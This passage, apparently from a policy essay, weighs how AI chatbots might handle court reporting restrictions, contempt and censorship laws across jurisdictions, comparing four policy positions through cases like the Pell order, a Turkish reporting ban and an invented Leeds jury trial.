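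Considering the purpose of the existing rules helps because legislators wrote them for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a human takes them but harmful when AI systems take them at great speed or scale. For example, when one neighbour tells another about a defendant's past, the law on publication probably doesn't apply, and the gossip almost certainly won't harm the trial. But a chatbot that has the same private conversation with 10,000 people could reach a juror. If a court held that private answers aren't publications, a model that followed only the letter of the 1981 Act could have all 10,000 conversations.

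But a policy based on purpose makes the developer something like a legislator. In Warwick, Judge de Bertodano heard arguments from both sides before she allowed the press to name two 17-year-old rapists. A chatbot that protected every young offender would withhold their names despite her decision. In the United States, it would withhold names that newspapers have a constitutional right to print and that legislators have never asked to keep secret. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Model Spec warns against a model that "privately decides" what its user really wants or "what future society should choose".

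A provider can avoid most of this by protecting accused children's names by default. The model would withhold a child's name until a judge had allowed publication or careful local newspapers had lawfully printed it. It could name the two teenagers in Warwick from the day the judge lifted their protection, and a 17-year-old in Ohio once the local press had done so. Local law would again affect the answer, but it could only release the model from a restriction. A country couldn't impose a new one simply by passing a law.

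Newspapers such as the Florida Star have long had policies of this kind, and readers who disliked them could choose another newspaper. Chatbot users have fewer alternatives because a handful of companies supply most chatbots, so a developer that protects people beyond what the law requires should at least publish its rule and apply it consistently.

### Complying locally and telling the user

The remaining position is to follow the law where the user is and disclose that something is missing. OpenAI has come closest to this. With disclosure, the user knows to look elsewhere, and a government can't hide how much it restricts. Disclosure also fits the idea that an AI company owes its users loyalty. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the Cambridge workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots have the features that traditionally justify a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty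 that a trustee or a lawyer owes. A lawyer who can't tell a client something would normally have to say that they are withholding information.

Disclosing that a chatbot has withheld information about a court case can cause the harm that the reporting restriction is meant to prevent. If the chatbot says it has left out a defendant's "previous convictions", a juror who reads this learns that he has some. Australian media companies broke the Pell order partly through hints of this kind. A chatbot that honestly explained an omission required by an English superinjunction would break the injunction, because its existence is secret.

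The chatbot should probably give the same notice whenever a user asks about the past of anyone facing a jury trial in England. It could explain that it doesn't discuss criminal records before a verdict, whether or not the defendant has one. As with the uniform refusal for the 30 rich families, the reply then wouldn't reveal whether there is anything to hide. But the chatbot would also have to withhold the fact that a defendant has a clean record, which his family might want people to know.

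This kind of notice gives users less than OpenAI has promised, because they can't tell from it whether anything is missing from the answer they're reading. A provider could partly make up for that by publishing how many orders it has received from each country and releasing the orders once they expire. For a superinjunction, it might have to delay publishing even the count.

### Laws that protect rulers

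The most serious objection to obeying contempt laws is that the same reasoning could apply to any valid law. Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code punishes insults to the king, queen, heir or regent with three to 15 years in prison. A company that obeys a judge in Auckland simply because the law requires it has no obvious grounds for refusing a prosecutor in Bangkok who enforces Section 112.

Contempt law can shield the powerful. In 2020 Singapore's High Court fined Li Shengwu, a nephew of the then prime minister, S$15,000 for contempt because he had written in a Facebook post for his friends that the country had a "pliant court system". Malaysia's punishment of Malaysiakini over comments about the chief justice is another example. So a model told to obey "contempt law" and ignore "censorship law" could still help shield the powerful.

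The objection already applies in practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reports that OpenAI has been working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, with content restrictions that fit Emirati law. That law makes it a crime to publish material online that damages the reputation of the state or its leaders.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, models follow local law only as far as it is consistent with the company's human rights commitments, which rule out persecution and "eroding participation in civic processes". Helping to track down a dissident would plainly violate those commitments, but it is much harder to tell whether leaving a minister's corruption trial out of an answer would.

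A provider could judge a restriction by whether an independent court made it, whether it ends at a known point, whether anyone can appeal against it, and whether it protects a particular person's interests. But some good restrictions fail these tests, and some bad ones pass.

In November 2014 a judge in Ankara banned reporting of a parliamentary inquiry into corruption allegations against four former Turkish ministers. The ban's stated purpose was to protect the men's rights. It was meant to last about a month, and the press could object to it. On paper it looked rather better than the lifelong anonymity that English law gives rape complainants without any judge's involvement. Parliament later voted not to send the men to trial.

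The UK has also had a hard case, though not a criminal one. In September 2023 the High Court in London granted a superinjunction that hid a government leak of data on nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The order protected people in danger, since the Taliban might have used the data to find them. But it also kept voters and most of Parliament from learning about a serious official failure and an expensive resettlement scheme until July 2025, a year after a general election.

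| Restriction | Independent court? | Known end? | Open to challenge? | Whom does it protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity for English rape complainants | Not needed; it is automatic | No, it lasts for life | A judge can lift it in limited circumstances | A private person |
| The Pell order, 2018 | Yes | Yes, the second verdict | Yes | A defendant awaiting another jury trial |
| The Turkish ban, 2014 | A judge, but of disputed independence | Yes, after about a month | Yes, but before a similar judge | Former ministers |
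| The Afghan superinjunction, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, but in secret | People at risk, and incidentally the government |
| Thailand's royal insult law | Courts enforce it, but critics dispute their independence | No | Mostly by defending a prosecution | The monarch and close family |

The independence of the court probably matters most, because the value of an appeal depends on it. In Turkey in 2014, the judges who handled such bans belonged to a small group created earlier that year, and another member of the same group heard any objection to a judge's decision. The Council of Europe's legal advisers later criticised this arrangement. But a company that ranked the world's courts by independence would be making a political judgement about each government, including those of countries where it has staff and wants customers.

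A time limit is a good test for restrictions that protect a jury, since their purpose ends with the trial, but a bad one for restrictions that protect a victim. The test of whether a restriction protects a named person's interest should exclude any interest in avoiding criticism of how that person uses public power. Otherwise, restrictions that shield kings and ministers from such criticism would pass.

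Another test is how much of the story people can still tell. When a New Zealand court suppresses a name, reporters can usually still describe the crime, the evidence, the argument and the sentence. The Turkish ban removed the entire inquiry from the news. The Pell order also does badly on this test, because it kept a whole trial out of the Australian press. From the Turkish government's point of view, the two bans have a good deal in common. Each stopped coverage of allegations against powerful men, for a limited time, on a judge's authority. They differ mainly in that a jury trial was approaching in Melbourne and nobody seriously thought the judge was doing Pell a political favour. Those are sound reasons to treat the orders differently, but a model can't identify them from the text of an order.

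For that reason, the company should apply these tests and publish the results, perhaps as a list of the kinds of restriction it follows in each country. A model that judged the Turkish courts in each conversation would give different answers to different users, and clever users could argue it into whatever they wanted. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether power comes from a fair process, remains accountable and operates openly. Those questions seem useful for recognising an extreme abuse, such as an order to erase an election result, but they are much less useful for telling the Pell order from the Turkish one in a few seconds.

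Some critics would reject compliance altogether, because a tool that can remove a name from every answer in one country will attract requests from worse governments than New Zealand's. This is a fair worry, but companies already need such tools for data protection and for local versions of their products, so refusing to protect children in Auckland wouldn't stop anyone from building them. Refusing would, however, preserve a simple public reason for turning down other governments. A company that can tell an interior minister "we never do this" is in a stronger position than one that has to explain why it follows reporting restrictions in Melbourne.

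It helps that law-following, as O'Keefe and colleagues define it, means refusing to break the law, not helping the state catch people who do. A chatbot that declines to repeat an insult about the Thai king limits a user's access to speech but doesn't report the user to the police. Because their proposal includes constitutional law, an official's AI agent in the United States should refuse an unconstitutional order to silence a newspaper. This protection depends on what a country's constitution guarantees, so it helps least in the countries where people most need it.

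A company that refuses to follow a bad law may lose access to every user in the country. Google stopped censoring its mainland Chinese search engine in 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, which the authorities then filtered and later blocked. OpenAI defends compliance partly on these grounds, as a way to give everyone access to AI. A Thai student who can't ask a model about royal insult cases can still get help with chemistry. That is a real benefit, but it could justify almost any concession, since ordinary users will always outnumber dissidents. A company that relies on this argument therefore needs a separate basis for deciding what it won't concede. I find this objection decisive against a model that obeys every valid local law. It is weaker against a published policy that covers children, complainants and pending jury trials, provided the company is willing to lose a market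 rather than go beyond that policy.

### Five people ask about one trial

An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. Mark Ellery is on trial before a jury in Leeds, accused of raping a woman he met at work. His name is public. The jury doesn't know that he has a 2016 conviction for assaulting a girlfriend. An American blog has published both the conviction and the complainant's name, and no judge has made a special order.

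A juror asks a chatbot whether Ellery, the defendant, has a criminal record. A reporter in Leeds asks the same question for an article to run after the verdict. Ellery's lawyer uploads the case file, which contains the earlier conviction and the complainant's name, and asks for a chronology. A neighbour asks who the complainant is. A reader in Chicago asks for both her name and Ellery's record.

The table assumes an English court would treat the chatbot's answers as publications. If it didn't, a model that followed only the letter of the law could tell the neighbour everything.

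| User | Obey valid law | Answer unless an order forbids it | Follow the purpose | Comply locally and say so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror | Withhold | Answer, unless she says she is a juror | Withhold | Withhold, with a general notice |
| Reporter | Withhold | Answer | Withhold until the verdict | Withhold, with a general notice |
| Accused's lawyer | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Neighbour | Withhold | Give the name, unless there is a privacy exception | Withhold | Withhold, with a general notice |
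| Reader in Chicago | Give both, if only US law applies | Give both, unless there is a privacy exception | Give the record but not the name | Give both |

The juror and the reporter are hard to tell apart because they may type exactly the same words. English law makes it a crime for jurors to research their own case, so a juror is unlikely to identify herself. If the chatbot answers anybody who claims to be a reporter, she can claim that too. The reporter therefore has to accept some inconvenience to protect the trial. The inconvenience is modest, since newspapers keep archives and the article can't safely run before the verdict anyway. The juror might find the blog without the chatbot's help, but she would have to look for it.

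A provider could offer verified accounts to news organisations, as the courts already do with their email lists. That would help an established newspaper more than a freelancer or a blogger. Reporters with verified accounts would also still be legally responsible for their work. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) states that the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

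Under all four positions, the model helps the lawyer. But a crude filter might delete the complainant's name from the chronology or stop the answer halfway, and a rule meant to keep the trial fair would then hinder the defence. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI allowed models to summarise or reorganise sensitive material that users supply, because a user who already has the information gains little from seeing it again. The model didn't need to check whether the user was a lawyer. It could work with what was in the file but wasn't supposed to fill in what was missing, so if the file called the complainant "X", the model shouldn't try to find out who she was.

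The case for answering the neighbour's question is the weakest. Knowing the complainant's name wouldn't help him follow the trial or judge whether it was fair, and he might use it to harass her. A policy of waiting for an order works worst here, and OpenAI's privacy rule would provide most of the protection.

The two parts of the Chicago reader's question should get different answers. Ellery's record could be part of a serious discussion of how English courts treat repeat offenders, and hardly anyone in Chicago will meet a Leeds juror. The complainant's name adds nothing to that discussion, and a single message from Chicago could reveal it to her colleagues. Only the policy based on purpose allows these different answers without a further exception.

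The chatbot's answers also have to change as the case proceeds. Once the jury returns its verdict, the chatbot can normally tell the reporter about the 2016 conviction, but it should stop again if appeal judges order a retrial. The complainant's name stays protected throughout.
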